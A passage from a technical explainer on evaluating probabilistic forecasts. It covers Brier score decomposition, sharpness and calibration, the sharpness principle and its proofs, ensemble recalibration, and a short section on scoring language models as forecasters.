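1. The average Brier score in group k is qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ². Multiplying this out gives pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ, which equals (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).
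2. The term qₖ(1 − qₖ) is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The total variance of the outcomes is o(1 − o), and it equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the frequencies between groups. The average of qₖ(1 − qₖ) is therefore o(1 − o) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − o)².
3. Averaging step 1 over the groups and inserting step 2 gives

Brier score = o(1 − o) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − o)² + Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)²

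The three terms are uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. It is also the score of a climatological forecaster, which is why *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on prediction tournaments, calls it "the score to beat". Resolution is large if the event is much more frequent in some groups than in others. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and frequencies. Meteorologists usually call it "reliability", although a lower value is better.

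For Cooke's coin, 50 heads in 100 tosses give an uncertainty of 0.25 and a miscalibration of 0, while 100 heads give an uncertainty of 0 and a miscalibration of 0.25.

We can apply the split to the rain forecasters by adding a third, C, who has the same information as B but is overconfident. C says "100%" on the days when B says "90%", and "0%" on the days when B says "10%".

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score | Standard deviation of stated probabilities |
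|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

B's resolution is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12. C's is the same, because it rains on 90% of the days in one group and 10% of the days in the other, regardless of the probabilities C forecasts. C's forecasts are off by 10 percentage points in both groups, so C's miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01.

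### Sharpness and resolution

C is sharper than B, but the extra sharpness adds no information about the rain and makes the score worse. Sharpness depends only on the stated probabilities, while resolution depends on how outcomes differ between the groups those probabilities define. A forecaster who said "10%" whenever B says "90%", and the other way round, would still have a resolution of 0.12, but her miscalibration would be 0.64 and her Brier score 0.73.

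Sharpness and resolution coincide for a calibrated forecaster. If pₖ = qₖ in every group, resolution is the variance of the stated probabilities, so B's resolution of 0.12 is the square of B's standard deviation of 0.35. For any other forecaster, resolution is the variance the probabilities would have after recalibration, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves. Recalibrating C means replacing each stated probability with the frequency in its group, which turns C into B.

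"Sharpness" had a different meaning in older papers. In 1963, the meteorologist Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into two parts, miscalibration and the average variance of the outcomes within groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) calls the second part Sanders's "sharpness" term. It equals uncertainty minus resolution, and lower values are better. It is 0.21 for A and 0.09 for both B and C, so C is no sharper than B in this sense. Unlike sharpness as Gneiting and colleagues define it, Sanders's sharpness depends on the outcomes.

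In 1983, DeGroot and his fellow statistician Stephen Fienberg published a way to split every strictly proper score into two parts, "calibration" and "refinement". Cooke describes refinement as their replacement for Murphy's resolution and notes that it applies only to well-calibrated experts. B is more refined than A, but the term doesn't apply to C until someone recalibrates C's forecasts. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) calls resolution "discrimination".

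### The split for other scores

The same split works for every proper score and for forecasts of a whole distribution. It compares the forecast F with the climatological forecast and with the recalibrated forecast, which is the actual distribution of outcomes in the cases where the forecaster issues F.

- Uncertainty is the expected score of the climatological forecast.
- Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecast improves on the climatological one.
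- Miscalibration is the amount by which the recalibrated forecast improves on F.

The expected score of F is therefore uncertainty minus resolution plus miscalibration. Neither resolution nor miscalibration can be negative, because under a proper score no other forecast based on the same groups has a better expected score than the recalibrated one. If the forecaster is auto-calibrated, F is already the recalibrated forecast, so miscalibration is zero. Tsyplakov used this fact in the proof covered in the next section.

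In the 2007 simulation, the climatological forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.798 and the ideal forecaster's is 0.564, so the ideal forecaster's resolution is 0.234. In the temperature example, the forecaster with the constant error bar and the one with the varying error bar are both auto-calibrated, so the 0.067 gap in their expected CRPS is due entirely to resolution.

The split is harder to compute from real data than the score itself, because it requires grouping cases with the same forecast. Evaluators of event forecasts usually sort the probabilities into bins such as 0 to 10%. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. In the extreme case where all of B's forecasts fall in one bin, their average is 30% and it rains on 30% of the days, so miscalibration and resolution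 are both 0. The terms add up to 0.21, while B's score is 0.09.

The difference comes from two further terms, the variance of the forecasts within bins and their covariance with the outcomes. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding both to resolution. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the sum of the usual three terms exceeded the Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25%. The corrected resolution depended much less on the number of bins.

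Even binning rarely works for forecasts of whole distributions, so Pohle estimated the split only for point forecasts, such as means and single quantiles, although the theory covers every type of forecast.

### Why scores disagree about wrong forecasts

The true distribution has the lowest expected penalty under every proper score, but two proper scores can rank a pair of wrong forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose the errors of a central forecast are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and forecasters state different spreads.

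| Stated standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.23 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 1.74 |

The forecaster who halves the spread does better than the one who doubles it under the CRPS, and worse under the log score. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the CRPS has this asymmetry for a distribution of any shape. Their argument explains why doubling costs exactly twice as much as halving in the table (0.092 against 0.046):

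1. The expected CRPS of a forecast F exceeds that of the true distribution G by ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx. This stays the same if F and G swap places, so stating 0.5 when the truth is 1 costs as much as stating 1 when the truth is 0.5.
2. Stretching the scale by a factor of 2 turns the latter case into stating 2 when the truth is 1. It also doubles the integral.

The log score behaves differently because it contains the squared error divided by the stated variance. For a normal forecast with the right centre and a stated standard deviation s, its expected value is 0.92 + ln s + 1/(2s²) when the true standard deviation is 1. The last term is 0.125 when s is 2 and 2 when s is 0.5. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the log score also penalises too little spread more than too much for several other families, including the exponential and Laplace distributions. It penalises too much spread more for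 the inverse gamma distribution, and both errors equally for the Cauchy distribution.

These results compare spreads that are wrong by the same factor, such as half and double the truth. The comparison can change when the spreads are wrong by the same amount. If the true spread is 1, stating 1.5 worsens the expected CRPS by 0.028, while stating 0.5 worsens it by 0.046. Bosse and colleagues had described the CRPS as penalising overconfidence and underconfidence similarly. That is roughly right compared with the log score, which worsens by 0.81 when the spread is halved and by 0.32 when it is doubled, but the CRPS does consistently favour the overconfident forecast when both spreads are wrong by the same factor.

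The choice of score affects rankings in real competitions. Buchweitz and colleagues re-ranked ten leading teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub by their forecasts of weekly deaths in US states. On average, the four teams with the widest distributions ranked two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in the M5 competition, in which teams forecast retail sales.

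The scores also differ in how they treat an extreme outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed, one with a mean of 60 and a sharper one with a mean of 80. If patients need 190 beds, the log score ranks the first forecast higher because its heavier tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The WIS ranks the second higher, with a score of 87.8 against 103.9 for the first, because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the forecast's 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so here the WIS ranks the more useful forecast higher.

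For yes-or-no events, the log and Brier scores can disagree about whether an overconfident forecaster beats an uninformed one. C gives a probability of 0 to what happens on 10% of days, so C's log score is infinite. If C says "99.9%" and "0.1%" instead, the log score is 0.69, worse than A's 0.61, while the Brier score is still 0.10, better than A's 0.21. Which ranking is right depends on the user. If protection costs 5% of the possible loss, a user pays an average of 0.05 of that loss per day with A's forecasts and 0.0875 with C's, because it rains on one in ten of the days when C's forecast leads her not to protect herself. If protection costs 50% of the possible loss, she pays 0.30 with A's forecasts and 0.20 with C's.

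A forecaster who is unsure of the right spread can adjust her forecast to the score. Suppose she thinks the true standard deviation is either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability, and has to issue a normal distribution. Her best choice is a standard deviation of 1.46 under the log score but 1.15 under the CRPS. If she could issue any distribution, an equal mixture of the two normal distributions would be best under either score. Under a proper score, she does best by honestly stating her whole belief, but most forecasting models can't produce every distribution. Buchweitz and colleagues conclude that forecasts chosen using a particular score may be systematically too wide or too narrow.

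### Scoring language models

Researchers now use these scores and their parts to evaluate language models as forecasters. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models for the probabilities of events from the betting site Polymarket. The models saw only the question, with no news or market prices. On about 1,500 questions resolved after June 2025, four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the overall frequency of "yes".

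A constant forecast of the overall frequency has a score equal to the uncertainty term, so a model's lead over that forecast equals its resolution minus its miscalibration. The lead was 0.024 to 0.033 for the Claude models, or 11% to 15% of the uncertainty, compared with 57% for rain forecaster B. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, which was worse than the constant forecast because its miscalibration exceeded its resolution.

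A well-calibrated forecast can still score badly because its resolution is low. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares, among other signals, the confidence that a language model states in words and the consensus in its behaviour. The expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is the average gap between stated probability and frequency across bins. It was 0.036 for the stated confidence and 0.043 for the consensus, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges, so someone who looked only at calibration would have had little reason to prefer either signal. But the consensus had more than twice the resolution of the stated confidence. These figures come from partly different sets of questions for each signal, so the comparison is less certain.

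Developers can also train a model directly on a proper score, and the choice of score may affect calibration and resolution differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the score. They used the AUC to measure how well each copy separates events that happen from those that don't. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, so it depends on the order of the forecasts, not their calibration. The table gives the results for 965 new questions.

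| Training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8) score | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The Beta(8,8) score is a proper score that gives most weight to errors near a probability of 50%. The model copy trained on it improved little in calibration, while the copies trained on the log and Brier scores cut their calibration error by about half or more. The log-trained copy was the best calibrated, and the Brier-trained copy was the best at separating events. The gaps between those two are small, and the main comparison used one training run for each score. All the copies would make the same forecasts if training could find the true probabilities, so the differences come from which errors each score penalizes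 most heavily during training.

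## Does the sharpest calibrated forecast have to be the ideal one?

Every proper score ranks the ideal forecaster first. Maximising sharpness subject to calibration doesn't involve a score, so whether it selects the ideal forecaster depends on the kind of calibration required. It does if the evaluator requires auto-calibration and measures sharpness suitably. If she only checks for a flat PIT histogram, she can choose a forecaster who is wrong in every case and sharper than the ideal one.

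### The conjecture

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured in 2007 that two goals are equivalent: issuing ideal forecasts, and maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They called this the sharpness principle. They stated it loosely on purpose, because they didn't know which kind of calibration it needed. It has a strong and a weak form:

- **Strong form:** the ideal forecaster is the only one who is as sharp as a calibrated forecaster can be.
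- **Weak form:** every sufficiently calibrated forecaster is at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster, though some may tie with her.

The evaluator needs at least the weak form to hold. Otherwise, a calibrated forecaster could be sharper than the ideal one, and an evaluator following the rule would select the wrong forecaster.

### When the forecast never changes

For a probabilistically calibrated forecaster who issues the same distribution F in every case, the weak form is the variance result that explained the tie between the two error bars in the temperature example. Gneiting and colleagues proved it in four steps:

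1. Pick one of the cases at random, with equal probabilities, and draw an outcome from its true distribution.
2. Compute the PIT of that outcome. It is uniform, because the forecaster is probabilistically calibrated.
3. Apply F⁻¹ to the PIT, which gives back the outcome. But applying F⁻¹ to a uniform random number always gives a draw from F. The outcome of a randomly chosen case therefore has the distribution F.
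4. Split the variance of that outcome into the average variance within cases and the variance of the true means between cases. The second part cannot be negative, so the variance of F is at least the first part.

Step 3 works only because F is the same in every case. If the forecast changes from case to case, the evaluator has to apply the F⁻¹ for the case she picked, and the result no longer has a single known distribution.

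### A calibrated forecaster who is too sharp

Two cases are enough to disprove the weak form for forecasters whose distributions change. The following example uses a general recipe from Gneiting and colleagues' 2007 paper. The true distribution is N(0, 1) in case 1 and N(0, 0.01) in case 2, so the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. In case 1 the forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.04). In case 2 she issues the same shape at half the scale, an equal mixture of N(0, 0.25) and N(0, 0.01).

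| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 (sum) |
| Forecast variance | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.65 (sum) |
| Forecaster's 90% interval | −1.28 to 1.28 | −0.64 to 0.64 | |
| Coverage of that interval | 80% | 100% | 90% (average) |

Her PIT histogram is exactly flat. If x is her p-quantile in case 1, for any probability p, then her p-quantile in case 2 is x/2, because the scale is halved. The true probability of an outcome below her p-quantile is Φ(x) in case 1 and Φ(5x) in case 2, where x/2 is 5x standard deviations from the mean. These two probabilities average to p, because their average is the probability that her mixture in case 1 gives to outcomes below x.

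She is overconfident in case 1 and too cautious in case 2. The 0.48 of variance she leaves out in case 1 outweighs the 0.12 she adds in case 2. With other settings of the recipe, her total variance can fall to almost half the ideal forecaster's.

Which forecaster has the narrower intervals depends on the interval level. Her 50% intervals are about half as wide on average as the ideal forecaster's (0.38 against 0.74), but her 90% intervals are slightly wider (1.92 against 1.81). An evaluator who compared 90% widths would correctly choose the ideal forecaster here, but only by luck.

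Under the other two kinds of calibration from the 2007 paper, the sharpest calibrated forecast doesn't have to be the ideal one either. A forecaster who states standard deviations of 0.75 and 0.15 in the two cases is exceedance calibrated, and her variances add up to only 0.585. For marginal calibration, *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) gives an example from Gneiting. The outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster divides this range into, say, ten equal intervals, picks one at random each time and forecasts that the outcome will fall inside it. Her average forecast is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the outcomes are, so she is marginally calibrated, but the outcome falls in her interval only one time in ten.

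### A proof that failed

Two years later, Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, announced a proof of the weak form for every probabilistically calibrated forecaster, with sharpness measured by average variance. The forecaster in the two-case example meets all of Pal's conditions, but her variances add up to 0.65, compared with 1.01 for the true distributions, so the result must be false.

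Pal starts with the same random draw as in the proof for unchanging forecasts and calculates the variance of the outcome in two ways. The first sorts the outcomes by case and is correct. The second sorts them by PIT value. Pal assumes that an outcome with a PIT of p is equally likely to have come from each case, so he takes an unweighted average of the forecaster's p-quantiles over all cases.

But a PIT value usually provides some information about the case. In the two-case example, an outcome above the forecaster's 95th percentile almost certainly came from case 1, because such outcomes practically never occur in case 2. If the PIT provided no information about the case, its values would have to be uniform within each case. That happens only when the forecast in each case is the true distribution, so Pal's step amounts to assuming that the forecaster is ideal.

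Pal (2010) published a correction in the statistics journal *Biometrika* under the title *Amendments and Corrections*. Machete reports a counterexample from Pal that is even easier to check than the first one. It fits a forecaster of waiting times:

- In case 1 she forecasts an exponential waiting time with a mean of 10 minutes. The true waiting time is the longer of two independent waits of that kind.
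- In case 2 she forecasts an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1 minute. The true waiting time is the shorter of two independent waits of that kind.

The probability that the outcome falls below her p-quantile is p² in case 1, because both waits have to be that short, and 2p − p² in case 2, because one short wait is enough. These average to p, so her PIT histogram is flat. Her forecasts have variances of 100 in case 1 and 1 in case 2, a total of 101, while the true variances are 125 and 0.25, a total of 125.25. Pal's assumption clearly fails here, because an outcome with a PIT of 0.9 is nine times as likely to come from case 1 as from case 2.

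The weak form might still hold if forecasters must be both probabilistically and marginally calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues didn't know whether such a forecaster could be sharper than the ideal forecaster if her distributions change from case to case. Machete argued that only the ideal and climatological forecasters have both properties, which would settle the question, but the argument fails with three cases. Suppose a forecaster issues the true distribution in case 3 and the average of the other two true distributions in cases 1 and 2. She has both properties but is neither ideal nor climatological. She isn't sharper than the ideal forecaster, so this example leaves open the question Gneiting and colleagues raised in 2007.

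### The version that holds

Tsyplakov proved the principle in his 2011 reply by making two of its terms precise. The calibration has to be auto-calibration, so that outcomes follow F whenever the forecaster issues F. The sharpness of F has to be the expected score that F assigns to itself, meaning the average penalty the forecaster would receive if outcomes really followed F. For the log score this is the entropy of F. For the CRPS it is half the average distance between two random draws from F. Both are small when F is concentrated. (Tsyplakov treats scores as rewards, so his signs are the other way round.)

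The proof is short:

1. Take all the cases in which an auto-calibrated forecaster issues a particular F. The outcomes follow F, so her average penalty in these cases is the one that F assigns to itself.
2. Average over all her forecasts. Her average score equals her average sharpness.
3. Under a proper score, nobody who has the same information as the ideal forecaster, or less, gets a better average score than she does.
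4. Since score and sharpness are equal for all auto-calibrated forecasters, including the ideal one, none of them is sharper than she is.

If sharpness is measured by the expected entropy of a proper score, no auto-calibrated forecaster is sharper than the ideal one. This is the weak form of the sharpness principle. If the score is strictly proper, an auto-calibrated forecaster can be as sharp as the ideal one only by issuing the same forecasts, which gives the strong form as well. Sharpness is still needed to identify the ideal forecaster, because the climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated too.

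In the two-case example, the climatological forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.01) in both cases.

| Forecaster | Average variance | CRPS her forecasts assign to themselves | CRPS she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.505 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| The one with the flat histogram | 0.325 | 0.280 | 0.336 |
| Climatological | 0.505 | 0.356 | 0.356 |

The forecaster with the flat histogram looks sharper than the ideal one by either measure. Her forecasts imply an expected CRPS of 0.280, but her actual CRPS is 0.336, so she cannot be auto-calibrated. Sharpness correctly ranks the two forecasters who are auto-calibrated.

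The strong form depends on how sharpness is measured. Variance is the squared error that a forecaster expects for her own mean, and squared error is a proper score, so no auto-calibrated forecaster has a lower average variance than the ideal one. But squared error depends only on the mean of F, so it is not strictly proper and ties are possible, as between the ideal and climatological forecasters in the table, or between the constant and varying error bars in the temperature example. Interval width is not the expected penalty of any proper score, so this argument doesn't apply to it. This is why the constant error bar could have narrower 50% intervals than the better-informed one.

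When forecasters are not auto-calibrated, two measures can disagree about whether someone is sharper than the truth. Machete, who prefers entropy to variance, gives an example in which the outcome is always equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster alternates between putting half of her probability on the bottom third of this range and putting half on the top third. Her histogram is flat. Her average variance is 0.0856, compared with 0.0833 for the true distribution, so the weak form seems to hold. But her entropy is −0.06 and that of the true distribution is 0, so by entropy she is sharper than the truth. Entropy gives the more sensible answer here, because no distribution over a fixed range is more uncertain than an even spread.

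The principle also applies only to forecasters who know no more than the ideal forecaster they are compared with. Tsyplakov (2014) points out that a central bank can use internal information that an outside examiner doesn't have. Its forecasts may then be sharper than the best the examiner could make and still be auto-calibrated, so the extra sharpness doesn't prove that the bank is overconfident.

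### Why more information gives a sharper ideal forecast

A less-informed ideal forecast is an average of better-informed ones. Rain forecaster A's 30%, for example, is the average of B's forecasts. Under any proper score, a forecaster who issues the average cannot have a lower expected penalty than one who knows which of the better-informed forecasts applies today and issues it. So any measure of sharpness derived from a proper score improves or stays the same, on average, when the ideal forecaster learns more.

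Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that the better-informed of two ideal forecasters has the lower expected score, unless her extra information leaves the forecast unchanged. The forecast is unchanged when that information is irrelevant to the outcome given what the other forecaster knows. Their proof holds for strictly proper scores and real-valued outcomes, whereas earlier proofs had covered only outcomes with a finite number of possible values.

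*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates this with three forecasters who each make the best use of what they know. Their forecasts fit an event that occurs after six independent stages, each with an exponentially distributed duration with mean 1. One forecaster knows none of the durations, another knows the first three, and the third knows the first five. The sum of such durations follows a gamma distribution, from which the variances and scores below are derived.

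| Stages known | Stages still uncertain | Variance of forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The gain is an average over cases, and more information can widen the ideal forecast in a single case. The temperature forecaster, for example, has to widen her 90% interval when she learns that tomorrow will be volatile, but her narrower intervals on calm days make up for this.

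More information also does not always improve a forecast of one feature of the distribution. Holzmann and Eulert construct an example with a quantile, which is what many financial risk managers forecast. Suppose a coin toss decides whether tomorrow's return comes from N(0, 1) or from N(3.29, 9). Both distributions have a 5th percentile of −1.645, and so does their mixture. Seeing the coin therefore doesn't help someone who forecasts only the 5th percentile, but it greatly improves a forecast of the whole distribution, because the mixture has a variance of 7.7 while the variances of its two parts average 5. A strictly proper score for distributions reflects this improvement, but a score for the 5th percentile does not.

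Two forecasters often each know something the other doesn't. If both are auto-calibrated, they can still be compared by sharpness. Suppose the outcome is the sum of three independent draws from N(0, 1). Forecaster X knows two of them and forecasts a distribution with variance 1, while forecaster Y knows only the third and forecasts a distribution with variance 2. X is sharper and has the better expected score.

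The pattern reverses for mean forecasts. Each is a single number with no spread, and the better-informed forecaster's numbers vary more from case to case. The expected squared error of an auto-calibrated mean forecast is the variance of the outcome minus the variance of the forecasts, which is 3 − 2 = 1 for X and 3 − 1 = 2 for Y. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) therefore treats high variability as desirable in auto-calibrated mean forecasts. The paper adds that without auto-calibration, a forecast may vary more simply because it is erratic.

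### Should calibration always come first?

Tsyplakov's proof covers only forecasters who are perfectly auto-calibrated. Pohle expects few real forecasters to qualify, because forecasters observe the relevant facts with some error, estimate their models from limited data and sometimes choose the wrong model. He tests the rule on an extended version of the 2007 simulation.

As in Pohle's earlier example, the noisily informed forecaster treats m as exact and the recalibrated forecaster allows for its noise, where m is μ plus random noise with variance v. The sign-reversed forecaster gets the sign of μ wrong. The table gives the results for v = 0.5, using squared error for the mean forecasts and the log score for the whole distributions. The squared error equals uncertainty, which is 2 here, minus resolution plus miscalibration.

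| Forecaster | Forecast | Resolution | Miscalibration | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Recalibrated | N(0.67m, 1.33) | 0.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Noisily informed | N(m, 1) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.77 |
| Sign-reversed | N(−μ, 1) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.42 |

The ideal, noisily informed and sign-reversed forecasters all issue distributions with variance 1, so sharpness cannot tell them apart. The calibration requirement correctly rules out the sign-reversed forecaster, whose forecasts are much worse than forecasts made with no information about μ. But it also rules out the noisily informed forecaster, whose 90% intervals contain only 82% of outcomes. If the only candidates are the noisily informed and climatological forecasters, the rule selects the climatological one, who knows nothing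 about μ and scores worse on both measures.

The noisily informed forecaster's squared error is 1 + v, so an evaluator who puts calibration first picks the worse forecaster whenever v is below 1. The limit is 0.91 for the CRPS and, as in the earlier example, 0.69 for the log score. If v is 0.8, an evaluator who uses the CRPS should prefer the noisily informed forecaster, and one who uses the log score should prefer the climatological one. How much miscalibration is worth accepting for a given amount of information therefore depends on the user's scoring rule.

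A defender of the rule can reply that recalibration can often correct miscalibration, but it can't supply information the forecaster lacks. The recalibrated forecaster, with a squared error of 1 + v/(1 + v), beats both the noisily informed and the climatological forecaster whatever v is. An evaluator who recalibrates every candidate before comparing their sharpness will rank them by how much they know. But recalibration requires a good estimate of v. Pohle doubts that many forecasters track their own systematic errors closely enough, and the errors may change when the economy or the climate does.

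Pohle instead proposes the calibration-resolution principle, under which forecasters should jointly maximise resolution and minimise miscalibration, without giving either priority. The principle follows from splitting the expected score into uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration. The 2007 rule is a special case. For an auto-calibrated forecaster, miscalibration is zero and resolution equals uncertainty minus the average score she expects for her own forecasts, so she maximises resolution by maximising sharpness. Pohle's principle also covers miscalibrated forecasters and point forecasts.

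Splitting the average score into resolution and miscalibration doesn't change how forecasters rank, because the two parts together determine the score up to a constant, but it helps explain the ranking. The noisily informed forecaster scores worse than the ideal one by 0.33 because of missing information and by 0.17 because of miscalibration, and she can fix only the miscalibration by herself. Pohle accepts that sharpness may remain important in practice, because resolution is so hard to estimate for whole distributions.

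Machete also wants to relax the calibration requirement, because a forecaster with a wrong model cannot expect perfect calibration. She should instead aim for sharpness subject to "some level of calibration", and her forecasts give early warning if they are sharper than the long-run distribution. Machete bases this partly on the argument that failed with three cases, but the advice doesn't depend on it. A harder problem is that Machete doesn't specify the level. A proper score sets the rate at which sharpness can make up for miscalibration, whereas "some level" leaves that rate to the evaluator.

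Machete compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts from 1993 to 2005, 44 for each horizon, with the long-run distribution of inflation. Every forecast for four or more quarters ahead was less sharp than that distribution, as measured by entropy. Tsyplakov's result implies that an auto-calibrated forecaster is on average at least as sharp as the long-run distribution, which is the ideal forecast for someone with no information. The Bank's distributions at those horizons were therefore too wide to be auto-calibrated, if Machete's long-run distribution is right. Machete estimated it from inflation between 1992 and 2004, a stable period that the Bank could not have known about when it issued most of the forecasts.

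## How can forecasters gain sharpness without losing calibration?

A forecaster can narrow her distributions and stay calibrated if she has been overstating her uncertainty, or if she learns something new about the outcome. She can correct an overstatement using only a record of her past errors. After that, only more information can make her forecasts sharper.

Suppose the temperature forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C but she states 3 °C. Her 90% intervals are 9.9 °C wide and contain the outcome 99% of the time. If she recalibrates by stating 2 °C, the width falls to 6.6 °C and the intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, as they should. If she had understated her uncertainty, recalibrating would have widened her intervals to the same 6.6 °C. Tsyplakov's result in the previous section implies that nobody with the same information can issue a sharper forecast that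 is still auto-calibrated.

To sharpen her forecasts further, a forecaster needs a better weather model, a sign that tomorrow will be volatile, or another forecaster's opinion. At the Stateline wind farm, the sharpest method used measurements from nearby weather towers. Weather forecasters usually get their information from ensembles, which they have to recalibrate because the raw ensembles tend to be too narrow.

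### Ensembles and their spread

Small differences in starting conditions grow faster in some weather situations than in others. The members of an ensemble therefore spread further apart on less predictable days, so their spread contains information about the likely size of the error. In 48-hour forecasts of air pressure for the Pacific Northwest, from January to June 2000, the correlation between the ensemble's variance and the squared error of its mean was 0.33, rising to 0.52 for daily averages over the region.

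The spread of an ensemble is usually too small, however. For example, all members may share the weather model's faults, and the resulting errors don't show up as disagreement between members. An ensemble can therefore rank days correctly by uncertainty and still understate the uncertainty on every day.

### Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression

In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed a correction that keeps the information in the spread. Meteorologists call it nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression or ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). If the members forecast X₁ to Xₘ and their variance is S², the predictive distribution is

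N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²)

The mean is a weighted combination of the members, and the term a removes any constant bias. In the variance, c accounts for the uncertainty that is the same every day, and d determines how strongly the stated uncertainty follows the ensemble's spread. Neither c nor d can be negative. Ordinary regression would use the average squared error of past forecasts as the variance of every new forecast. With d above zero, the variance instead changes with the ensemble's spread.

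For example, suppose an ensemble has a variance of 0.25 on the calm days of the earlier temperature example and 4.25 on the volatile days, while its errors have variances of 1 and 9. Its 90% intervals then contain the outcome on 59% of calm days and 74% of volatile ones. With c = 0.5 and d = 2, the stated variances become 1 and 9, as in the forecasts with the varying error bar. If the ensemble's spread were unrelated to the size of its errors, the fitted d would be close to zero and the stated variance would be nearly constant.

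### Fitting by minimum CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues chose the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS on recent forecasts. This is practical because the CRPS of a normal forecast has a formula:

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the forecast's mean and standard deviation, y is the outcome, and φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of N(0, 1). A computer tries values for the coefficients, calculates μ and σ for each past day, averages the scores, and adjusts the coefficients until the average stops falling.

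The traditional alternative, maximum likelihood, is equivalent to minimising the log score on the same data. The table compares the two methods for 48-hour forecasts and intervals with a target coverage of 66.7%.

| Variable | Fitted by | Coverage | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (mb) | log score | 68.1% | 4.92 | 1.394 |
| Pressure (mb) | CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.393 |
| Temperature (°C) | log score | 72.7% | 5.92 | 1.615 |
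| Temperature (°C) | CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.606 |

Fitting by the CRPS produced narrower intervals than fitting by the log score, with coverage closer to the target, although the scores barely differ. The log score grows with the square of the standardised error z and the CRPS only in proportion to it, so a few days with very large errors in the training data push the log-score fit towards a wider spread. Buchweitz and colleagues likewise found that the log score penalises too little spread more heavily than too much.

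The length of the training period also affects sharpness. Gneiting and colleagues tried periods of 19 to 62 days. With fewer than 30 days the intervals were too narrow, and beyond 45 days the forecasts slowly got worse, presumably because the weather model's biases change with the seasons. They chose the most recent 40 days.

### How much the correction achieved

Over 39 test days in spring 2000, the corrected pressure forecasts had a CRPS 16% lower than the ensemble with only its biases removed. Correcting the calibration sometimes also increased sharpness. In about 28% of the pressure forecasts, the corrected interval was shorter than the range of the five members. At Hope Airport in British Columbia on 25 May 2000, for instance, the members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 mb, while the corrected interval with the same stated probability ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 mb.

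The Hope forecast did not use the spread, because the fitted d was zero. Over the preceding 40 days the correlation between variance and squared error was only 0.11, too weak to be useful in the regression. d was negligible on most test days, so most of the gain in this study came from a better centre and a correct average spread rather than from input-dependent uncertainty. When Gneiting and colleagues dropped members with negative weights and recomputed the variance, d was mostly above zero, but the forecasts were no better.

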